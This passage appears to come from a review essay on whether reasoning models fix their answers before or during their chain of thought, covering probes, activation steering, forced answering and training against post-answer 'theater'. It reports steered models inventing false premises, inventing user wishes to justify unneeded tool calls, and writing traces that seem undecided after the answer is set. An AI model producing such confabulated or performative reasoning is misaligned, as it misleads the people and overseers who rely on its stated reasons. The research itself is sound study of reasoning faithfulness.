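As a control, the researchers steered the models equally hard along random directions perpendicular to w. They needed this control because strong enough steering in any direction damages a model, and a damaged model that guesses between two options will change its answer half the time. With random steering, the share of answers that changed generally leveled off at about half. Steering along w changed more answers than random steering for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, where random steering had less effect.

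When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model makes up a premise that supports the answer. One model, steered toward yes on a sports question about Lionel Messi, a footballer, wrote that he is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

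Cox and colleagues use these patterns to argue against two other explanations. If steering had only damaged the models, they say, the models could not have produced false premises that fitted the wrong answer so well. And if steering had changed the answer only by changing the reasoning, the models would not have written true premises before a wrong conclusion.

Hallucination, where a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow, was more common than either confabulation or non-entailment. GPT-5-mini classified the responses, and Cox and colleagues had it reclassify a random 200 to check its consistency. In the first round, it had labeled 108 of those 200 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Hallucination also became relatively more common as steering got stronger, so over half of the sample looks more like damage from steering than a skillful defense of a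 chosen answer.

The confabulations could also come from the model reasoning normally from a false premise. Cox and colleagues looked up which vocabulary tokens the probe directions favored most, and for anachronisms they found words such as "impossible". Pushing the model along such a direction might change what it treats as true rather than directly set its answer. This is harder to believe for the Messi example, because a general tendency to find things plausible doesn't explain why the model gave him the one sport that fit the sentence.

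In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeat the experiments on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower than in the instruction-tuned models on the other tasks. Steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that reasoning models mostly settle their answers in the trace, because reinforcement learning has made the trace useful for getting answers right.

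The method may not suit GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each question, drawn from the When2Call or BFCL benchmark, contained a user's request and usually a list of tools, such as a function that looks up the weather. The model had to decide whether to call one. The researchers trained separate logistic regression probes at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the trace. Each probe turns an activation x into a probability of a tool call, σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

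Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the AUC before the first reasoning token was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. They suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty.

The probe's readings before the trace and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time. If a model called a tool on half of the questions, two unrelated readings would agree about half the time, so 80% would be well above chance. In the remaining cases, fewer than a fifth, the early probe may have made a mistake or the model may have changed course as it wrote. Not every decision about acting can be read early. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that can abstain from acting and whose decision formed late in the reasoning.

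Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with a difference of averages, in this case between responses with and without a tool call, using only activations from before the trace. They report that steering flipped the decision about whether to call a tool in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, GLM-Z1-9B switched to calling a tool on 79% of the BFCL questions where it had originally made no call, but it dropped only 11% of its calls on When2Call. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

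In one example, a user told Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool it had was one that sets the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, the model wrote that it had no way to play audio, and declined. With steering, it still wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, but concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

Two other language models served as judges and compared steered responses with the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, both judges gave the same classification to 58 responses in which steering had produced a tool call. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

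Steering left many choices unchanged. When a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, steering Qwen3-4B against tool calls made its trace 3.57 times as long and filled it with doubts about whether the tool accepted states as well as cities. The model then made the same call it had made without steering.

Qwen3-4B can also answer without a reasoning trace, and steering worked less well when it did. On When2Call, the strongest steering toward calling a tool flipped 62% of choices with reasoning and 29% without. That gap would be hard to explain if steering acted only on a choice the model had already made. Steering probably worked partly through the trace, although a longer response also gives it more tokens to act on.

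### First guesses that the reasoning overturns

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made the model answer each question 64 times before it had written any reasoning, then compared these quick answers with its answer after a full trace. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the majority quick answer from DeepSeek-R1 was right 3.3% of the time, against 76.7% with reasoning. Even when R1 only had to count a letter in a word, with questions in Chinese, the figures were 55.8% and 99.2%, so on tasks like these the final answer often differs from the first guess.

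The guess still affects the reasoning. Dang and colleagues split the questions into two halves by how far the model's quick answers were from its final one. Across three reasoning models and three tasks, traces were 21 to 43% longer in the half where the quick answers were further from the final one. When asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", R1 tended to guess two. It reached the correct answer, three, in its first stretch of reasoning, then used many more tokens checking.

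Within a task, the traces took about as long to reach their first answer whether the guess was near or far, which Dang and colleagues cite as evidence against the possibility that difficult questions cause both bad guesses and long traces. They also planted guesses in a 14-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on statements about particular words. Its traces averaged 455 tokens after training on wrong counts for the test words and 356 after training on wrong counts for other words. Training on correct counts for words that it had guessed badly shortened traces from 601 tokens to 412.

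The planted errors lowered accuracy only from 89.5% to 83.4%. If the planting worked, the reasoning still reached the right count in most cases.

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the trace had produced an answer, which shortened the rest of the trace by 31 to 53%. They think that looking back at the question revives the first guess, and they found that attention to the question rises sharply just before the model writes a word like "wait". But without the question, the model also has less to check its answer against, which could shorten the trace whatever the first guess was.

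Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo passed activations from just before the recommendation to a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, and asked it whether the first model would recommend walking or driving. For six responses that ended in "drive", it answered "walk" five times. The sample is very small, but the second model usually answered "drive" when given activations from unrelated text, so a bias toward "walk" doesn't explain the result. The six responses seem to have overturned a leaning toward "walk" that was still readable shortly before the recommendation.

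### Steering that continues through the trace

Both steering studies took their direction from activations before the reasoning, but neither changed only those activations. Cox and colleagues added w at every position after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer, but not at the colon. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model both while it processed the prompt and while it wrote. The experiments therefore show that steering in this direction during the reasoning can change the outcome, but not that the model's state before the reasoning had fixed it.

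Suppose a juror leans toward a guilty verdict before deliberations begin. Someone then whispers "guilty" in his ear throughout the deliberations, and he votes to convict. The whispering may well have changed his vote, but we can learn little from this about whether his first leaning would have decided it without the whispering.

The same problem weakens the argument from non-entailment. In the example where the reasoning found limes to be cheapest but the final answer contradicted this, the model was still being steered when it produced the answer token. The steering could have changed that token directly rather than through an earlier answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. That would separate an effect on the answer token from an effect on the reasoning, but the reasoning would still be steered throughout.

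In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen 3.5 model toward autonomy either only while it processed the prompt or only while it wrote. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could ask the user for help or act by itself. Without steering, it asked an average of 1.04 times per task. Steering during prompt processing reduced this to 0.24. With steering during writing, the average was 0.74, and the difference from the unsteered average was small enough to be chance. Yap concludes that the model commits itself to asking or acting while it processes the prompt.

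This comes closer to showing that an early state settles a choice, but it may not apply to other models. Three quarters of this model's layers replace ordinary attention with a running state that they update token by token, and Cox and colleagues got their effect with steering that began only after the prompt. Yap's direction also came from prompts written to bring out bold or cautious behavior, so it may represent a general tendency to act rather than a particular choice the model has already made.

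Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models only at the last token of the prompt, or for a few tokens starting there. Across four models, steering even one token often kept much of the effect of continuous steering on refusals, sentiment and politeness. It could also influence whether a model put its answer to a mathematics problem in a box, even though the model wrote its reasoning in between. Zhu and Zhu did not try to change which answer the model gave. They say the effect might persist in an altered internal state or in the words the model wrote because of the steering, and that their experiments cannot show which.

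### An experiment on the first state

A similar method could test verdicts. In the baby Shark case, a researcher would shift the activations at the last token before the trace toward a tool call, then let the model write without further interference. The control would be an equally large shift in an unrelated direction. If the first shift produced a tool call and the control did not, the state before the trace would have influenced the verdict.

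The researcher would then swap the traces. One run would combine the shifted state with the original trace, which argued that the volume tool can't play songs. If the model still called the tool, the early state would have affected the verdict without going through the written reasoning. Another run would combine the original state with the trace from the shifted run. If the model called the tool in this run, the early state would have affected the verdict at least partly by changing the written reasoning.

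The shift would keep having an effect after the first token, because the altered keys and values would stay in the cache throughout the trace. Some runs would therefore have to restore the original keys and values after a few tokens, so that only the words written by then and their stored activations could carry the effect. Running the model on those words again from an unaltered start would isolate the effect of the words themselves.

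If shifting the activations at one token didn't change the model's answer, the result would be difficult to interpret. Dang and colleagues trained a probe on activations averaged over the question's tokens, and it predicted the most common quick answer with 85% accuracy. A leaning toward that answer may exist at many positions, and a shift at one would then leave the others unchanged.

One alternative is activation patching, which *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes as replacing activations in one run with activations from another. A researcher could patch the whole prompt, but that would also replace most of what the model has stored about the question, so a changed answer might mean only that the model had answered a different question.

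Even a successful shift would show only that the early state influences the verdict. To show that it determines the verdict, a researcher would have to put good reasons for the other answer into the trace and find that the verdict stayed the same. The results with wrong reasoning suggest that many of the early answers on anachronisms would change in this test.

### What the early answers mean for the three conditions

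These experiments mostly test the causal condition, that different deliberation would have led to a different verdict. A model can have an early answer and still meet this condition. The anachronism answers barely changed when dots replaced the reasoning, but over half of them changed when the reasoning supported the other side. In those cases, the verdict depended on the content of the reasoning, although the model could have reached it without any. The case against the causal condition is stronger for social judgments, where wrong reasoning changed only 10 to 38% of the answers. But some of the inserted arguments were probably bad enough to ignore, so the model may have kept its answers because it weighed those arguments correctly.

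The evidence on the rational condition is weaker. The steered traces show that a model can produce reasons to suit an answer researchers steered it toward, but they don't establish how often a model does this when nobody interferes.

The commitment condition remains almost untested here. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed without having found a decision. The car-wash responses that ended in "drive" also suggest that a model can have a readable leaning before it has settled on an answer.

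## The point in the reasoning where the answer stops changing

Reasoning often overturns a model's first guess, and when it does, the answer must change for the last time at some point in the trace. The text after that point didn't produce the answer, though it may have tested it. Two groups of researchers looked for this point in 2026. Siddharth Boppana and colleagues at Goodfire asked how early someone could predict a model's answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence that settled it.

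### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from two benchmarks. GPT-OSS 120B is a larger version of the OpenAI model in Cox and colleagues' appendix. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that tend to take several steps. At each step of a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

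Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict R1's answer from activations in randomly shortened traces. Cox and colleagues' probes had read one fixed token, but a probe that read one token at an arbitrary point in the trace predicted only 32% of R1's answers correctly on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted combination. Its predictions were right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace.

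They also used forced answering, reading off the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. They then showed the question and the unfinished trace to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the first model seemed likely to choose. They told this text-only reader not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't favor an option yet.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were right far more often than the reader early in the trace, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU traces performative reasoning, meaning that the text reads as undecided even after the answer can be decoded from the model's internals with high confidence.

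They measure this with a performativity rate. They divide each trace into bins of 5% of its length, find how fast each method's accuracy is rising in each bin, and average the difference:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs from 85% to 95% over a whole trace, and the reader's from 35% to 95%. With slopes measured per full trace, they average 0.1 and 0.6, so the rate is 0.5. The actual rates were:

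| Model | Benchmark | Probe against reader | Forced answers against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares how fast the methods improve, not how far apart they are, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 therefore means that each stretch of text helped the probe and the reader about equally, as one would expect if the model were working out its answer as it wrote. The probe could still have detected information that the text didn't reveal. The MMLU rates also depend on how cautious the reader is, since it will give "N/A" to a trace that goes through all four options neutrally, however obvious the answer is. The high accuracy of early forced answers on MMLU doesn't depend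 on the reader, and is better evidence that R1 could often have stopped near the start.

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models distilled from R1. The probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for R1. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and climbed steeply only in the second half of the trace. The researchers infer that larger models can recall more of the answers, while smaller ones have to derive them through reasoning. This is plausible, but some of the apparent difference between models may come from weaker probes. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed at many layers, perhaps because the probe training was unstable.

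### Doubts in confident traces

It's odd for a model to write "wait" or "let me reconsider" if it already has its answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then picked out the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These confident traces contained 0.020 such remarks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. In a 50-step trace, that is one remark compared with a little over two. The ratio was similar for GPT-OSS, at 0.053 compared with 0.096.

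Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the remarks are mostly genuine. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the remarks appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. That is hard to reconcile with a rate that only halves in the confident traces. In one confident trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

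The definition of a confident trace also relies on hindsight, because it excludes every trace in which the model was confident but later switched answers. In one of the researchers' examples, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% for the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace mentioned a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. Viewed on their own, the steps just before that would also have looked like performative reasoning.

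It is less clear whether such remarks reflect a change of mind or help cause it. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probe's confidence in its leading answer moved by 20% between two steps, and looked for remarks within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, so the remarks seemed to follow the change. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they report in the main text that remarks came before shifts. But in an appendix, they report that on MMLU, reconsiderations followed 59% of GPT-OSS's shifts and only 35% of the stretches without one, so the association may run in both directions. Other windows and thresholds changed the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent order.

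They also tested the probe as a signal to stop reasoning and answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, but gives no thresholds. In the body of the paper, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both settings kept 97% of the original accuracy. A lower threshold stops the trace sooner, so the two sets of figures probably come from different thresholds. If a model would have answered 90% of questions correctly, keeping 97% of that accuracy means it answers about 87% correctly. The rest of the trace might have corrected some of the lost answers, as in the Python example.

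### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used forced answering to follow each trace sentence by sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond. For a trace of n sentences, they built n + 1 truncated prefixes:

Xᵢ = P + start marker + Cᵢ + end marker + S

Here P is the prompt, Cᵢ is the first i sentences of the trace, and the markers open and close the thinking segment. S is a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which makes the model answer at once. The amount of reasoning included increases from none in X₀ to the full trace in Xₙ.

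The step confidence pᵢ measures how strongly the model favors an answer after i sentences. The threshold lies halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence with the full trace:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

If pᵢ is at or below τ, the model has no guess yet. If it is above τ, the model has a final guess when the forced answer matches its eventual answer, and a mid-guess when it doesn't. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that raises the confidence most:

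i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Suppose a model has to say how many divisors 36 has, and writes five sentences. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| i | Sentence added | Forced answer | Confidence in forced answer | Confidence in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 36 is 2² × 3². | 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Each prime can appear once or twice, so there are 2 × 2 = 4. | 4 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
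| 3 | But a prime can also be absent, which makes 3 × 3 = 9. | 9 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Listing them gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36. | 9 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | That is nine, so the count is right. | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The table has two confidence columns because Scalena and colleagues define pᵢ in two ways. Their main text uses the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently favors. With this definition, τ = 0.20 + ½(0.98 − 0.20) = 0.59, so the model has no guess after sentence 1, a mid-guess of 4 after sentence 2, and a final guess from sentence 3 on. But the largest rise in that column is 0.40, at sentence 2, so the formula would put the commitment boundary where the model adopted a wrong answer.

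An appendix instead uses the probability of the first token of the final answer. In that column, the largest rise is 0.81, at sentence 3, which is clearly the boundary the researchers have in mind. But the threshold with this definition is 0.54, and the model's confidence in 9 after sentence 2 is only 0.15, so there is no longer a mid-guess. The researchers seem to need the first definition to get their labels and this one to get their boundary.

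In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise in the final answer's probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually arrived in a jump. An average over many traces can hide this. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives models more and more of their own traces and plots the average probability of the final answer, which rises in nearly all the models. Traces that each jump at a different place could produce a curve like that.

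Gemma 4 often reached the boundary early, after 13 to 23% of the trace's tokens, depending on the benchmark, while gpt-oss-20b often reached it after 43 to 68%. In every trace that Scalena and colleagues evaluated, the confidence then stayed above τ until the end. They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

These figures can't show how often a model has its answer before it starts to reason, because the researchers kept only traces in which reasoning improved the output. They dropped every trace where the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining traces, something in the text had to produce the answer, and the experiment locates it.

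To check that the two sides of the boundary differ, the researchers took gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces and changed a share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, this fell to 61%. With 50% of the numbers changed, the rates were 72% for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

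The comparison is somewhat lopsided because a model with a corrupted ending could still take its answer from clean working earlier in the trace, while a model with a corrupted beginning has no clean working to use. Corrupting half of the numbers in the ending changed 28% of the answers, so the text after the boundary can influence the answer even if it normally doesn't.

A model often switches from one favored answer to another before the boundary. On MATH-500, many of gpt-oss-20b's traces contained at least one mid-guess, an answer the model favored with an average probability of 0.69 before dropping it. Those traces averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The wrong guesses also tended to recur. When the model attempted the same problem twice, the two traces typically shared 71% of the mid-guesses that appeared in either. In these traces, the final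 answer depended more on the model's writing than it had when the model first favored an answer, as the causal condition requires.

### Difficulty or model family

Scalena and colleagues say that the amount of epiphenomenal reasoning depends more on the model family than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depends on how hard the task is. The results differ partly because Scalena and colleagues removed questions that a model can answer from memory, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those questions. The studies also measure different things and share only one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond.

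Each group's results also show the effect the other group found. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS's performativity rate was almost 20 times R1's, a large difference between models on the same task. The boundary in gpt-oss-20b moved by 25 percentage points from one benchmark to another. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also reports an effect of difficulty. Averaged over eight reasoning models, the first candidate answer came later in the trace on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. Perhaps difficulty mostly determines how much of the trace a model needs, and training determines how long it keeps writing once it has an answer.

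At first glance, one study's results suggest that the point where the answer stops changing depends on difficulty, or at least on the choice of task. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. At the end of each step they applied the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer got a probability above 0.3, and the trace as having arrived if its text already contained the correct answer. Commitment and arrival agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

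Agreement averaged 27% on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, and 78% on GPQA-Diamond. The differences among the four main models were small enough to be due to chance, but these averages hide large differences between models on single benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was above 89% for four of the nine models and below 26% for the other five.

Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches they detected as confabulated steps, in which the model has supposedly settled on its answer but keeps writing. Their criterion doesn't quite establish this. It requires that commitment and arrival disagree and that the probability of the correct answer barely changes during the step. A model that assigns the correct answer a steady 5% probability after that answer has appeared in its trace, perhaps in a list of the options, would also meet the criterion. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather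 than the model's own, so a model that settles firmly on a wrong answer never counts as committed.

Li and colleagues tested whether confabulated steps matter by cutting traces at them and making the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step. But for each trace they chose the confabulated step with the highest probability of the correct answer, which biased the comparison in its favor. The advantage over cuts one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond there was none. In another test, they replaced a confabulated step with text from a different trace. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0. So the steps they identified probably contribute less than their neighbors, though few single steps contribute much.

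They also report that reasoning improves accuracy most where commitment and arrival agree least, with a correlation of −0.42. That result comes almost entirely from ProsQA, and without it the correlation is +0.09.

### Training against the leftover text

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to train models to stop writing once they have their answer. Their method, ProFIL, defines the commitment point c as the first step after which the forced answer is correct. Later steps count as "theater", and the theater ratio of a trace with T steps is (T − c)/(T − 1). In the example about the divisors of 36, c is 3 and T is 5, so the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5.

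Forcing an answer after every step would be slow during training, so Parekh and Goyal did it in advance on traces from the original model. They used the results to train a probe to recognize the theatrical steps from that model's activations. They then trained the model with the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1, with eight outputs per question. They ran each output through a frozen copy of the original model so that the probe could score it. If the average score was too high, the output got no reward and had no direct effect on the update.

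Suppose four of the eight outputs are correct and the filter removes two of them. A quarter of the outputs then receive a reward, as in the earlier example of R1's training, so the two remaining correct outputs again get an advantage of +1.73 and the four wrong ones get −0.58. The two filtered outputs get an advantage of zero, so ProFIL neither reinforces nor penalizes long-winded correct answers.

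The clearest result was on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the share of traces that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. Across four benchmarks, the reductions ranged from 11 to 100%, but the 100% was on grade-school mathematics, where the probe had flagged only three of 500 traces to begin with. Because the same probe had shaped the training, Parekh and Goyal also asked GPT-4.1 to judge 100 programming traces from each model without seeing the scores. It rated 49% of the ordinary model's traces as faithful and 73% of ProFIL's. (The conference abstract of *Drop the Act* attributes the same 24-point gain to a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.)

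A length penalty produced the shortest traces on LiveCodeBench but raised the share the probe flagged to 37.4%. The model seems to have cut useful reasoning and kept the padding.

It is less certain whether ProFIL lowers accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, the best score during training rose from 30% to 37% when the researchers sampled several outputs per problem. But when the finished models always chose the most likely token, the ProFIL model solved 24 of 131 problems (18.3%) and the ordinary model solved 28 (21.4%). That difference is too small to show that the filter did harm, but the result doesn't show that the removed text was useless either.

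### Whether a check that changes nothing is idle

Parekh and Goyal say that ProFIL preserves self-correction by construction, because c is the first point at which the forced answer is correct. In one of their examples, a model answers 1,200 and then corrects the answer to 200. The correction falls at c, so the method counts as theater only what the model restates afterwards. But the program calculates c using the right answer, which the model doesn't have. When the model with the divisors of 36 reaches 9, it has just discarded one wrong total and has no guarantee that this one is better. Listing the divisors is a sensible way to check, and ProFIL counts the list as theater only because the total happened to be right.

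Most checks confirm the existing answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues collected traces on five mathematics benchmarks and looked at what happened after the first candidate answer. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate was the same answer or another correct one. The model usually replaced a wrong answer with a correct one in under 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

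In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish rechecking an intermediate result from rethinking the whole approach. They had GPT-5 classify the steps and found that about 85 to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the result the model already had. They then built a system that detects when a model is starting a recheck, looks up how similar rechecks turned out, and tells the model to move on if those rarely found a problem. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so many of the rechecks were unnecessary, at least for a system with records of earlier ones.

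But we should expect even good checks to confirm most answers. Suppose a model's first answer is right 95% of the time, and its check catches half of the errors and never flags a correct answer. The check will then leave the answer alone 97.5% of the time, while cutting errors in half. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified reasoning task, where checking improves accuracy as long as the checker's error rates stay within certain bounds, even if the checker isn't strong.

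Cutting a trace at the commitment boundary doesn't show whether the later reasoning would have corrected a wrong answer. If the model answers 9 both at the boundary and at the end, the later reasoning made no difference this time, but it may still have been a check that could have changed the answer. Similarly, a woman who tries her front door every night may find it locked 99 times out of 100, and those 99 nights don't show whether she would lock it if she found it open. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the answer a model would give if forced to stop, and they warn against concluding that the later text has no function.

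In Boppana and colleagues' Python example, continued reasoning overturned an answer that a probe had given a 90% probability. Li and colleagues took finished reasoning traces and added an instruction to verify each step, using 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on a logical deduction task, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65% on another logic task. Asking a model to check its reasoning can therefore change many answers, for better or worse, though a check that researchers request may differ from one that the model starts by itself.

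*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the model already favored the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and still favored it at every later point the researchers measured, even though it had half its reasoning left to correct the mistake. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often the model recovered from a wrong answer it favored at the midpoint.

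The direct test is to insert an error and let the model continue writing. In the divisor example, a researcher could change the third sentence to "which makes 3 × 3 = 8" and let the model finish the trace. If it lists nine divisors and corrects its answer to 9, the list was a real check, and the answer of 9 could still have changed in the original run. If it lists nine divisors but writes that the count of eight is right, the list was not a real check. Scalena and colleagues' number corruption comes close to this test, but they made the model answer immediately, before it could correct the error.

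## Whether a readable answer is a decision

An answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it, so reading an answer before the trace ends does not show that the model has already decided. Some researchers use terms that may suggest it has. Boppana and colleagues at Goodfire describe what their probe reads as the model's belief. In a theorem about what reasoning models can compute, He and colleagues call an answer "committed" once a simple circuit could read it from the question and the finished trace.

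A probe that gives an answer a probability of 95% could be picking up a settled verdict, a leaning, or just facts that make the answer predictable. Suppose a woman is about to add 204 and 443 on paper. Anyone who sees the sum can predict that she will say 647, based on the question and her being good at sums. She has no view about the total yet, and the adding will settle it. If she vaguely remembers getting 647 yesterday, but would drop that figure if the columns came out differently, she has a leaning. Once she has added the columns and written down the total, she has a settled verdict.

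The difference matters for the causal condition. The woman's answer is predictable from the start, but it depends entirely on her adding, so she meets the condition.

### What a probe can work out for itself

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's activations hold no more information about a linguistic property of a sentence than the sentence itself does. The model computes its activations from the sentence, and processing can't add information. Likewise, the question already determines the sum, so a powerful enough probe could find 204 and 443 in the activations and add them itself.

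In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label that a probe can only memorize. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real labels right and 92.8% of the random ones, while a linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. Because the neural network could memorize so many random labels, its score on the real ones is much weaker evidence of what ELMo's activations encode.

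Pimentel and colleagues object that if the aim is to measure information, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. They may be right about information, but whether a model has decided depends on work the model has already done, so it matters if the probe did some of that work.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. For a model's answers, one alternative is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Shreya Mendi and Brinnae Bent did this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, which read part of a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664, barely above the text classifier's 0.631. After the reasoning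 it was 0.976, though by then the trace may have stated the choice. When they fine-tuned the model to choose without reasoning, a probe reached 0.997 before any output, compared with 0.621 from the text. A probe at the end of the prompt can therefore find a choice when the model makes it there.

Activations can predict an outcome better than the text does without showing that the model has made a decision. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations from the first step of a trace predicted whether the reasoning would succeed, with an AUC of 0.787. A simple classifier that saw only the words of that step scored 0.197 lower. The activations therefore held information that the classifier couldn't get from the words, but it would be odd to call a predictable failure a decision by the model.

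A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment, from a paper he co-wrote, with models trained on data where some linguistic property never varied. The models didn't need the property, but probes could still learn to predict it from their activations.

### Answers that appear only at the end

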